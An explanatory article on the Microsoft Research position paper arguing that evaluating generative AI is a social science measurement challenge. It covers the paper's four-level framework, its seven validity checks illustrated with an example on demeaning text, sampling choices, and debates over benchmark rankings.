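# "Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge": the Microsoft Research position paper

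## The paper and the measurement theory behind it

*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* is about how people test generative AI, which includes chatbots, image generators and other systems that produce content on request. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) published it in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main research conferences in machine learning (ML). It is a position paper, so they argue for a view and illustrate it but report no experiment.

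The paper argues that testing a generative AI system for reasoning or demeaning language poses the same problem as measuring ideology or democracy, because all of these concepts are abstract and people dispute what they mean. It concludes that ML researchers should learn from social scientists, who write down one explicit definition of a concept before building a test for it, and then check both the definition and the test.

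Wallach and colleagues want to borrow the social sciences' procedure for building and checking a test. They do not propose giving chatbots the exams and questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, and they warn against carrying human tests over to AI naively.

### The authors

Seventeen of the 20 authors listed Microsoft Research as their affiliation. Meera Desai and Abigail Jacobs were at the University of Michigan, and Angelina Wang was at Stanford. Some of the Microsoft authors were members of the company's Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC), which Hanna Wallach founded in 2022 within Microsoft's New York research lab. Microsoft Research's *STAC* page describes a team of researchers, applied scientists and linguists who focus on measuring the risks, capabilities and performance of AI systems.

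Wallach's job had changed with the technology. According to Ray (2024), in *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, a feature on Microsoft's news site, Wallach's early tests had clear right answers, such as whether a model had found the cats in a picture or transcribed speech correctly. With generative AI, the team had to measure what Wallach calls "fuzzy human concepts", such as fairness or psychological safety. By 2023 it was already working in the order that the paper would recommend. It consulted Microsoft's accessibility staff and community leaders about what fair and unfair representation of disabled people looks like in an AI system's answers, turned the findings into a definition, and used the definition to develop ways of measuring the risk. Company leaders use such measurements when they decide whether a system is ready for release, and Microsoft offers its customers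 a testing tool that the team helped to develop. The authors were therefore writing about a method they had already used and in which their employer had a stake. Ray gives no figures on how well the method works.

### Why reasoning is harder to measure than height

In the paper's sense, a measurement is a record of the amount of some concept. The record can be a category, a rank, a number where only differences are meaningful, such as a temperature in Celsius, or a number with a true zero, such as a length. A measurement instrument is whatever produces the record, such as a ruler for height. For a chatbot, it may be a set of questions with a scoring rule, written guidelines for the people who label its answers, or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories).

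Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the difficulty by starting with the easy case. Someone measures a person's height N times with a ruler, and each reading is the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

Here h is the true height, ĥₙ is the nth reading and εₙ is its error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of the readings approaches h as N grows, and nearly everyone agrees on what the readings measure.

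Even measuring height requires decisions, such as whether to include hair and shoes, and whether standing height is the relevant one for a person who uses a wheelchair. Errors also don't always cancel out. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more, so averaging more profiles would not remove the exaggeration.

Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, cannot be measured directly. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, such as income, education and occupation. To do this, they need a measurement model, which is an explicit assumption about how the unobserved quantity relates to the observed ones. The crudest model sets status equal to income, s = i. Another researcher might assume that i = 4s², or that income varies randomly around status. Perfect income records would not show which assumption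 is right, because each is about how income relates to something nobody has observed.

The visible part can also go wrong. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefits system that counted a claimant's income over a rolling month. Someone who received a monthly wage of £1,000 on 30 March and 29 April appeared to earn £2,000 a month, and lost benefits as a result.

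Democracy and reasoning are also hard to measure because people disagree about what the words mean. Some political scientists call a country democratic if it follows certain procedures, above all free elections, while others also count social and economic outcomes. A chatbot that reaches the right answer to a math problem by a faulty argument has reasoned well under one definition and badly under another. Better data cannot settle these disagreements because they are about what to measure.

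Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a measurement captures the intended concept. Reliability is the consistency of the results when someone repeats the measurement. A test can give a chatbot the same score on every run and still measure something else, such as how many of the questions appeared in the chatbot's training data.

### Where the ideas come from

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the American Psychological Association's Committee on Psychological Tests, which tried between 1950 and 1954 to specify what a test's makers should investigate before they publish it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, report that the committee found it could not give coherent advice without distinguishing four types of validity (predictive, concurrent, content and construct), each of which called for its own kind of research.

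Predictive and concurrent validity both depend on a criterion, which is an independent measure of what really matters. The investigator gives people the test, obtains the criterion measure for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. An investigator could validate an aptitude test for pilots this way, because some trainees go on to qualify and others do not. Content validity concerns whether the test items represent the whole subject the test is supposed to cover.

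Meehl and R. C. Challman first formulated construct validity, the committee's chief innovation, in a subcommittee. It deals with tests of qualities such as anxiety, which have no independent measure that could serve as the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl proposed treating the claim that a test measures anxiety much as scientists treat a theory. Correct predictions support the claim, and many correct predictions about outwardly different kinds of behavior support it more than predictions about very similar ones. Evaluators of generative AI often face the same problem. There is no agreed answer key for how much a system reasons or how far its output demeans people, so a single comparison with labeled data is not enough to show that an evaluation measures either one.

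Specialists in psychological and educational testing later stopped treating the types of validity as separate and individually sufficient, and came to see the various procedures as different kinds of evidence for one overall judgment. Samuel Messick, a leading figure in that shift, also widened what the judgment covers. Wallach and colleagues credit him with first proposing, in 1987, that the consequences of a measurement should be fundamental to its validity. For example, a language exam changes what teachers teach, and on Messick's view any assessment of the exam should include that effect. Wallach and colleagues adopt the idea but note that its focus is very different from that of the other checks. Those checks concern whether a number means what its users think it means, and a number can pass all of them and still lead to harm when someone acts on it.

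The paper takes its framework from political science. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) wanted to set a standard that quantitative and qualitative researchers could share, and to clear up a vocabulary in which they had found 37 adjectives attached to the word "validity". They divided measurement into four levels: the background concept, with all its competing meanings; the systematized concept, one explicit formulation that a researcher adopts; the indicators; and the scores for particular cases. Wallach and colleagues keep the four levels but change some of the terms. They call the step from the background concept to the systematized one "systematization" instead of "conceptualization", and they split Adcock and Collier's "indicators", which cover both the variables and the procedures for scoring them, into indicators and measurement instruments.

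Adcock and Collier most wanted to separate disputes about a measure from disputes about the definition behind it. Suppose an index gives Mexico a democracy score of 5 out of 10 for the years before its long-dominant party lost the presidency in 2000, and a critic objects. The critic may mean that the index captures its definition of democracy poorly, or that the definition is wrong. Adcock and Collier counted only the complaint about the index as a matter of validity. They thought the complaint about the definition was important but wanted scholars to argue it separately, because a test of validity needs one fixed definition to test against. Without one, the same score could be valid for one meaning of democracy and invalid for another.

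Adcock and Collier allowed for researchers to revise a definition after seeing the scores it produced. In parts of Central and South America, voters had elected civilian governments more or less freely while the military kept control of whole areas of policy. Indexes that looked only at elections could rate these countries highly. Many scholars thought this was plainly wrong, and some amended their definition to require that an elected government actually have the power to govern. Adcock and Collier's diagram includes this kind of revision, with steps leading back from scores to indicators, from indicators to the definition, and from the definition to the background concept.

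Four years before the ICML paper, Jacobs and Wallach brought this body of thought into computer science in work on fairness. They argued that many of the harms researchers had traced to computer systems come from a mismatch between a construct (their word for what the later paper calls a concept) and the way a system measures it. School districts in the United States use changes in students' test scores to measure teachers' effectiveness. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, counts any new arrest for a misdemeanor or felony within two years as reoffending. Police records show arrests, but an arrest is not the same as a crime, and a defendant's chance of arrest depends partly on where the police are looking.

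Jacobs and Wallach then applied the argument to fairness itself. They held that the rival mathematical definitions of a fair system, which computer scientists had been treating as competing measures of one thing, express different understandings of fairness. They argued that the disagreement is therefore about values and that people should debate it openly in those terms. Many of the people the systems affect most are shut out when the debate is conducted in mathematics. The 2025 paper makes nearly the same case for generative AI, with reasoning, stereotyping and memorization instead of fairness. It calls a dispute over the definition a conceptual debate and a dispute over the instruments an operational debate.

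### From workshop paper to ICML

The argument first appeared in November 2024 in a workshop paper of about two pages, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024). NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, listed it at workshops on evaluating evaluations and on statistical questions about large models. A much longer preprint followed in February 2025. The version in the July 2025 ICML proceedings is 20 pages long.

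The preprint differs from the workshop paper in scope as well as length. The abstract in the NeurIPS listing covers concepts related to the "capabilities and risks" of AI systems. The text of the workshop paper has "capabilities, impacts, opportunities, and risks", and both 2025 versions have "capabilities, behaviors, and impacts". In the workshop paper, Wallach and colleagues explained opportunities and risks as possibilities, such as the possibility of a privacy violation. The later wording covers what a system can do, what it does and what it causes, which are easier to tie to observations.

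A more important change concerns the checks for validity. In the workshop paper, three processes link the four levels: systematization, operationalization and application. The authors present seven ways of checking validity, taken from the fairness work, as tools for operational debates, and they quote Adcock and Collier's warning about testing validity against a concept with several competing meanings. In a note on their diagram, they say they changed some terms but not the ideas.

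The February 2025 preprint adds a fourth process, interrogation, in which the authors apply the same seven checks to conceptual debates. A colleague who notices that a definition of demeaning text omits common slurs is now checking validity, whereas Adcock and Collier would have called this discussing the concept. The quoted warning is gone. The authors now call their framework a "variant" and its core ideas "very similar" to the original, which understates the difference. They have good reason for the change, since they think ML researchers neglect conceptual debates in particular, and the checks help people who dislike a definition make more specific objections. But Adcock and Collier had a fixed definition to test against, and once the definition is also being tested, a bad result no longer shows where the fault is. The authors accept this for several of the checks, writing that a failure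 may indicate a fault in the definition, the instruments, or both.

The preprint also has an appendix on sampling, or choosing which of a system's outputs to measure. Political scientists often begin with a set of cases already in hand, and Adcock and Collier's levels do not cover this choice. AI evaluators usually have to make it themselves, and it affects what their scores mean. A score for demeaning text means something different when the outputs come from ordinary use than when they come from people trying to provoke the system. The appendix follows a companion paper by an overlapping group, *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks, and Impacts* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024), which also extends Adcock and Collier's framework.

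Jacobs and Wallach had offered two tools, reliability and validity. In the workshop paper, the authors still ask whether measurements are "reliable and valid", but in the corresponding sentence of the later preprint they ask only whether the measurements are valid.

The authors sharpened the abstract for the ICML version. The February abstract opened by calling the measurement tasks "especially difficult", while the July one says they "lack sufficient scientific rigor", which shifts the fault to the people doing the testing. Wallach and colleagues also shortened the closing promise from checks on the validity of instruments and their measurements to checks on "validity" alone, which suits a framework that now includes testing definitions. A plain-language summary accompanies the final abstract and states the central demand, that evaluators decide what to measure, and why, separately from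 how. One of its examples is memorization, which an evaluator may define in a way that does not match the definitions most relevant to copyright infringement.

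## How the framework turns a disputed concept into a checked measurement

Wallach and colleagues link the four levels of their framework with four processes. Systematization turns the background concept into the systematized concept, a definition tied to things people can observe. Operationalization turns that definition into measurement instruments. Application means using the instruments on a set of data to get measurements, and interrogation means checking the definition, the instruments and the measurements for validity. The paper's main example is measuring how much text that demeans social groups appears in the outputs of a system built on a large language model (LLM).

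### Writing the definition

The background concept covers every social group and every understanding of what it means to demean one. Evaluators first have to choose the groups, which in the example are women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They also need a definition, and the authors take one from their co-author Su Lin Blodgett, for whom demeaning text has "dehumanizing or offensive associations" or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two people could accept that wording and still disagree about whether a particular joke threatens anyone's dignity. The authors therefore turn to research in fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics for features of a text that a reader can point to, and arrive at five linguistic patterns:

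1. equating a group with an animal
2. advocating animal-like treatment of a group
3. equating a group with an inanimate object
4. noting qualities of a group that are like those of an inanimate object
5. equating a group with a disease or disorder

The patterns come from *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the position paper. It lists four kinds of demeaning text, and all five patterns fit under one of them, dehumanization, so the example's definition is narrow from the start.

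Each pattern becomes an indicator, a whole number that records how often the pattern occurs in one output. The definition also has to include a rule for combining the indicators. Here the rule is addition:

D = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

D is the extent of demeaning text in one output, and x₁ to x₅ are the counts of the five patterns. To measure a set of outputs, evaluators add up the values of D. The rule implies that a comparison with a disease is exactly as demeaning as a comparison with an object, and someone could reasonably reject that claim about the concept.

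Counting how often each pattern occurs is also a choice. In the workshop version of the example, Wallach and colleagues used a classifier that labels each pattern as present or absent, so an output that compares women to animals twice gets the same label as one that does so once. This suits the workshop paper's stated aim of measuring the prevalence of demeaning text, while the later paper sets out to measure its extent.

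A full definition needs more detail than five short phrases. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Wallach's group, uses sentence templates with slots as definitions. One template for hate-based rhetoric covers text that refers to a target group and expresses hate toward it. Each slot has a list of permitted values, such as religion for the group or a slur for the expression, and each value has its own definition. This format makes some mistakes easier to find. In one AI-drafted definition, migration status appeared in the list of permitted groups but not in the general description of "target group". An annotator who worked from the description would have counted different texts from one who worked from the list.

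### Building the instruments and using them

The evaluators now need people or programs to do the counting. Sociolinguists know how to identify linguistic patterns, and members of the three groups may notice things that outsiders miss. Crowdworkers are probably the cheapest but may need more training. Whoever does the work needs written guidelines that define each pattern, give examples and counterexamples, and explain how the pattern might look in different contexts. Wallach and colleagues also recommend pilot studies to uncover ambiguities before the real annotation. If the work turns out to be too expensive or too hard, the evaluators may have to revise the definition.

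Suppose the annotators read three outputs. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Output | Animal | Animal-like treatment | Object | Object-like qualities | Disease | Total, five patterns | Slurs | Total, six patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

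With the original five patterns, the annotators find 4 occurrences, and two of the three outputs contain at least one. A colleague then points out that the definition leaves out slurs. The evaluators add slurs as a sixth pattern, and the annotators find one in output B. The total rises to 5, and all three outputs now count as demeaning, although the outputs and the annotators' judgments about the first five patterns have not changed.

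Whether slurs belong in the definition is a conceptual debate. An operational debate would start if a second annotator found only one comparison with an animal in output A. The total under five patterns would then be 3 instead of 4, but the definition would not change. Better annotator training might settle the disagreement about output A, but not whether to count slurs. Wallach and colleagues think that separating the two debates also lets more people take part. Someone with a disability may have a view on which patterns are demeaning without knowing how to audit a classifier, but they have little to respond to if the definition exists only inside the classifier.

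To test how much definitions of the same concept differ in practice, Agarwal and colleagues labeled the same texts under three definitions of hate-based rhetoric, one adapted from a published study and two drafted with AI. They then measured how well the labels from one definition predicted the labels from another, on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement over knowing how common each label is. The scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.505 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.124 to 0.317 for definitions of digital empathy. Labeling errors would also lower the scores, so the definitions may not account for all of the disagreement, and a low score does not show which definition is better. Still, evaluators who say they are measuring the same concept may be recording quite different features of a text.

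### The seven validity checks

Because demeaning text has no agreed answer key, the authors combine seven kinds of evidence. The table illustrates each with one line from the example.

| Check | Question | In the example | Where the fault lies if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the definition, instruments and measurements look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the patterns leave out slurs. | In the part that looked wrong |
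| Content validity | Does the definition cover the important parts of the concept, and do the instruments match the definition? | People with disabilities object that the patterns leave out calling them "inspirational". | In the part under inspection |
| Convergent validity | Are the results similar to those from validated instruments for the same or a similar concept? | Evaluators compare the annotators' counts with a classifier's. | In the instruments if both follow one definition; otherwise unclear |
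| Discriminant validity | Are the results different from measurements of different concepts? | Evaluators compare the counts with a measure of hostile text. | Unclear |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the results confirm what people already know about the concept? | Demeaning text is a common source of user complaints, so the counts should reflect that. | Unclear |
| Predictive validity | Do the results predict something related that is not part of the definition? | Evaluators use the counts to predict which users' messages mentioned the groups. | Unclear |
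| Consequential validity | What are the effects of measuring, and of using the results? | A filter based on the counts blocks text that disabled users wanted for writing about their own lives. | Possibly in neither |

Checking face and content validity can show whether the definition or the instrument is at fault, because the person checking examines each separately. Face validity is only a first impression, so it needs support from other evidence. Content validity takes more expertise to assess and has three parts. Contestedness is whether people dispute the concept or how to measure it. Substantive validity means that a definition should include all the relevant features of a text and no others, and that the instruments should match the definition of each indicator. Structural validity concerns the rule for combining the indicators. Wallach and colleagues imagine an audit that finds a bug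 leaving one indicator out of the sum. If the bug dropped the disease pattern from the invented data, the five-pattern total would fall from 4 to 3. The share of outputs with at least one pattern would still be two out of three, so a team that reported only the share could miss the bug.

Convergent validity can isolate a problem with the instruments only when the instruments being compared follow the same definition. If annotators and a classifier both look for the same five patterns and their counts differ widely, at least one of them is making mistakes. If their counts match, the definition may still be bad. For instance, both would give output B a zero and miss the slur. The comparison also needs an instrument that has already been validated. Jacobs and Wallach warn that a poorly validated one creates a false sense of security. For example, two programs that both use arrests as a stand-in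 for crime will probably rate the same defendants as risky.

Tests of discriminant, hypothesis and predictive validity cannot show on their own where a fault lies. Suppose a user complains about output B, which scored zero under the five patterns. The annotators may have overlooked one of the patterns, or the definition may lack a needed pattern. Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating this kind of test with another instrument that follows the same definition. If a classifier finds one of the five patterns in output B, the annotators probably missed it. If the classifier also finds nothing, the definition is the more likely source of the fault. This evidence is not conclusive, because a classifier trained on the annotators' own labels could repeat their mistakes, and the user may have complained about something else.

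Discriminant validity is also hard to assess because demeaning and hostile text overlap. Evaluators should worry if the two sets of measurements are nearly identical or have nothing in common. The expected overlap depends on how "demeaning" is defined. For example, calling disabled people "inspirational" sounds flattering, so a definition that includes it should overlap less with negative sentiment.

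The example of predictive validity is weak. A useless instrument that only counted mentions of women would probably pass, since a system asked about women tends to mention them. Jacobs and Wallach concede that the distinction between predictive and hypothesis validity is blurry, and that some researchers treat them as the same thing.

The harms that consequential validity covers can begin before anyone uses the results. Annotators may burn out from reading distressing text. Members of the groups may feel excluded if the evaluators consult them only after the definition is finished. Choosing three groups also gives the others lower priority.

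The results of each check apply only to the setting where evaluators ran it, so Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to repeat the checks whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

### Choosing which outputs to measure

A system's score also depends on which outputs the evaluators collect. The population is the set of outputs they want to draw conclusions about, and the sampling design is their method for selecting from it. To find out whether ordinary users are more likely to see demeaning text or stereotypes, evaluators might take a random sample of outputs from typical use over a few weeks. This works as long as people don't use the system very differently at other times. Developers building safeguards may learn more from adversarial use, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad outputs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of typical outputs and 30% of adversarial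 ones were demeaning. A team that mistook the adversarial rate for the typical rate would overstate the problem thirtyfold.

Chouldechova and colleagues build these choices into the framework. They describe every measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population, and they argue that evaluators should define, operationalize and apply all four parts, not only the concept. For example, the total of 4 occurrences and the two-in-three share are different amounts, and adding slurs raised the total by 25% and the share by 50%. An instance could be an output alone or an output with the user's message, and an annotator might judge "Yes, they are" differently after seeing the question.

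Defining the amount also involves statistics. Evaluators first state which quantity they want to know about the population, then choose a way to estimate it from the sample. If outputs A, B and C were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of demeaning outputs under the five-pattern definition would run from about 9% to 99%. With a range this wide, a team could collect more outputs or change the sampling design. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover how to carry out the steps, what to measure or what decisions the results should inform.

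An unreleased system has no typical use to sample. Wallach and colleagues reject the idea of giving it messages that users sent to an older system, because what users type depends on the answers they have already received.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the problem reverses a ranking. Two models each succeed on 90% of routine writing requests. The new model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on 30%, so the new model does at least as well on any fixed set of requests. The new model also writes excellent answers more often, and users who get one move on to harder requests. In the second round, the old model receives 80 routine and 10 difficult requests, and the new model receives 10 routine and 80 difficult ones. The old model succeeds on 83.3% of its requests and the new one on 72.2%. On the old model's second-round requests, the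 new model would have scored about 4 points higher than the old one. The harder requests lower its success rate by about 16 points, which leaves it 11 points behind.

Li also derives a condition under which the two kinds of test must agree on which model is better:

|gap on the old model's requests| ≥ shift in requests × spread of the new model's success rates

The shift is the share of requests that would have to change type to turn one model's mix into the other's. In the second round, the shift is 7/9 and the spread is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so their product on the right side is about 0.16. The gap on the left side is smaller, about 0.04, so replaying the old requests does not guarantee the correct ranking.

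*Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment in which replaying only the user's last message, without the earlier turns of the conversation, materially changed 44.7% of answers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) keep the whole conversation up to a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. They acknowledge that this may miss how users adapt to the new model, but in preliminary experiments they found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns.

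Wallach and colleagues are right that replayed messages are not a sample of the new system's typical use, but the messages seem to work better as an approximation than this objection implies. In a study of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues correctly forecast the direction of change 92% of the time for categories of behavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predicting the direction is easier than predicting the rate, and a new model from the same company may not change users' habits much. But on its alignment blog, OpenAI also reports "surprisingly accurate" predictions of failure rates from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

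Wallach and colleagues mention simulated users as an alternative, provided evaluators validate them carefully. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM-simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. An AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which LLM simulated the customer. The simulations represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least accurately. The study did not concern demeaning text, but a simulation that represents some groups poorly is a risky basis for measuring how a system treats those groups.

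### What the framework leaves open

Wallach and colleagues set no threshold for when a measurement is "sufficiently valid". They call this question one of the trickiest parts of checking validity and say it has no definitive answer. They ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are high, and for a clear description of the definition, instruments and checks behind every measurement. A company deciding whether to release a system still needs a cutoff, and two teams could choose different ones from the same evidence.

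The paper covers reliability only briefly. Pilot studies may reveal disagreements among annotators, but it suggests no statistic for agreement and no acceptable level. Jacobs and Wallach did discuss whether an instrument gives stable results over time, citing among other examples a New York teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year. They left out agreement between raters because they considered it less relevant to quantitative methods, yet the demeaning-text example depends on human raters.

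LLMs add another source of variation, since the same message can produce a different answer each time. If the total changes when a team repeats its evaluation, the cause could be the system or the annotators. To tell which, the team would have to generate several answers to each message and have several people annotate each answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using LLMs to judge other models' outputs, covers both reliability and validity.

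## The case against current AI evaluation and the views that oppose it

Wallach and colleagues argue that people who evaluate AI often go straight from a background concept to a measurement instrument. Without a systematized concept in between, it is hard to know exactly what the instrument measures. They give three examples, some of which fit this criticism better than others.

### The three examples

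StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are widely used benchmarks (standard tests with a scoring rule) for stereotyping in language models. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences, one more stereotyping than the other, and the tester records which one the model treats as more probable. Both benchmarks define stereotypes in general terms, but neither ties its definition to features that a reader could point to in a text, so the crowdworkers who helped build the tests had to rely on their own understanding. One worker might count "Dutch people are tall" as a stereotype, while another might leave it out because it is true on average.

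The charge is weaker for mathematical reasoning. The benchmark MATH starts from a definition based on problem-solving, while FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, starts from one based on contributing to mathematical research. Wallach and colleagues concede that most such benchmarks involve light systematization, such as choosing whether to score the final answer or the steps, but object that the definition stays incomplete and gets mixed up with other decisions, such as where the problems come from. Those decisions can limit what a score shows. AIME, a school competition also used as an AI benchmark, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that a good score on it would not predict how a model does with larger numbers. The most concrete evidence Wallach and colleagues cite is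 that some models' arithmetic scores depended on how often particular numbers appeared in their training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. But other researchers had found this without using the framework.

A system regurgitates when it reproduces training data word for word or nearly so, which matters for privacy and copyright. One definition covers training data that appears in any use of the system, and another covers only data an adversary could recover efficiently. Evaluators also have to decide whether a translation counts and how long a passage must be. A system that repeats 40 tokens (words or parts of words) of a novel has regurgitated it if the minimum is 30 tokens, but not if it is 50. Wallach and colleagues name no benchmark that gets this wrong, so the example is better evidence that definitions matter than that evaluators skip them.

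### A review of 445 benchmarks

Three examples cannot show how common the problem is. Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, picked out 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark, and had 29 experts answer a fixed set of questions about them.

They found that 78.2% of the papers define what they measure, but that figure would include definitions as loose as StereoSet's, so it is only weak evidence against the charge. Two other results support the charge more strongly. Only 53.4% of the papers give any evidence that the benchmark measures the intended concept, and only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compare models.

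Of the definitions that the papers do give, 47.8% are for concepts with disputed meanings, such as harmlessness. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), a paper on power and injustice in AI evaluation, adds these to the papers with no definition and reports that more than half of the benchmarks have one problem or the other (the figures imply about 59%). Unlike omitting a definition, defining a disputed concept may not be a fault, because a paper that adopts one explicit definition has done part of what Wallach and colleagues ask for.

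The percentages are also rough. Two experts reviewed each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that Wallach and colleagues list among the mathematical benchmarks. They judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, although scores have probably risen partly because the questions appeared in training data. They mainly doubted whether the score measures logical reasoning, since the questions also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

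### The objections that the paper answers

Wallach and colleagues reply to six objections they have heard in conversation. Three are mostly about effort, and in response they concede that getting the field to adopt the framework will be a lot of work. The other three are about whether anyone needs the framework.

Some evaluators already compare their instruments with labeled data and think that is enough. Wallach and colleagues respond that this covers only one narrow kind of validity. They make a better argument in a footnote, noting that labels can be in common use even if no one has validated them.

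Labeled data can be enough when nobody disputes the labels and the claim is modest. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe this standard case. A model f has an average error on n labeled examples of

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the penalty for the model's answer. The average is a good estimate of the model's error on new examples under three conditions: the model is independent of the test data, the test examples are independent draws from the same population as the new ones, and there are enough of them. None of this requires a theory of reasoning or intelligence. Evaluators need one when they want to say something about more than this task and this population.

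Another objection is that AI evaluation is not social science. Wallach and colleagues reply that people use these systems for subjective, "human" tasks, so measuring many of the relevant concepts is a new type of social science. This argument is persuasive for stereotyping but much less so for mathematics. The framework doesn't depend on it, though, because the framework applies to any concept that is abstract and disputed, including mathematical reasoning.

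Calling AI evaluation social science could also encourage evaluators to give AI systems tests designed for humans. Wallach and colleagues warn against doing so naively, with good reason. A small change of wording can change a language model's answer, but exams for people seldom repeat a question in several phrasings. The categories used for human abilities may also not suit models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, describes how Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the scores of 591 models into abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit.

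Wallach and colleagues are least convincing when they answer the objection that current tests "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They say that this is no longer good enough now that companies deploy AI so widely, and that the tests have well-known limitations. But a flawed test can be adequate for a particular use, and they offer no evidence that evaluators who follow their framework make better decisions.

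### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and the author of *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, thinks benchmarks are for ranking models. On this view, it matters little that a score of 80% has no clear meaning, as long as a model that scores 80% really is better than one that scores 70%.

The evidence comes mainly from ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) recreated its test data by following the original collection procedure. Models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed much the same. On one version of the new test, none of the top 13 models moved by more than one place.

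In 2024 Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt tried a harder case. They built ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in scale but differs drastically in content, and trained six influential types of model on it. Accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet, but the six models ranked in the same order, and the gains from one to the next were similar.

If rankings are this stable, researchers can disagree about what image classification is and still agree on which model does it better. An engineer choosing between two designs may need only the ranking. Hardt's view also explains how the field made so much progress with tests that fail many of the validity checks.

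However, ImageNot changed the pictures and categories but kept the task of choosing the right label. When people dispute a concept, its definition can change too. Suppose system A produces four dehumanizing comparisons and no slurs, while system B produces one comparison and five slurs. A is worse by 4 to 1 if slurs don't count, and B is worse by 6 to 4 if they do. More data would not settle whether slurs should count.

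The evidence from language models is also more mixed. Kearns compared 4,395 of them on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic tasks. The average correlation between two tasks' rankings of the models was 0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Some disagreement is to be expected because the tasks are different. Still, which model is better can depend on the task.

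Companies can also distort rankings. Branford and Kraft cite Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said the company's team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results for Llama 4.

### What a ranking leaves open

Freiesleben and Zezulka accept a good deal of Hardt's case. They think ImageNet's rankings support the conclusion that computer vision has progressed, although its error rates say little about error rates on other images. But they insist that a benchmark result supports a conclusion only with the help of further assumptions, which they write as

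M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured performance of a set of models F, A for the assumptions, and I for the inference someone wants to draw. Deciding whether to deploy a model requires assumptions that ranking engineering methods does not.

Their example is WeatherBench, which compares weather forecasting models. In 2023 GraphCast became the first machine learning model to beat a leading physics-based system on several of its measures. An energy company would still have had reasons to hesitate before using GraphCast. It gives a single forecast with no estimate of uncertainty, which energy planners depend on. Its longer-range forecasts are often blurry, which is a way of hedging. The standard measures often penalize errors about storms too lightly. The benchmark also uses data that physical models have already cleaned up, which a company may not have when it needs a forecast.

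Some errors also do more harm than others. If a company overestimates sunshine, it may run short of power, while underestimating it leaves a temporary surplus. A measure that treats the two errors alike could rank the models in the wrong order for this company. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that WeatherBench lets users add their own measures, so users can fix this problem, but only if they have worked out what the forecasts are for.

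A ranking has a winner even when every model is poor. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. When researchers resampled the test data for grades, the top model changed in more than half of the trials. A welfare agency that looked only at the ranking would not learn that it should probably use none of the models.

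### Two other routes to validity

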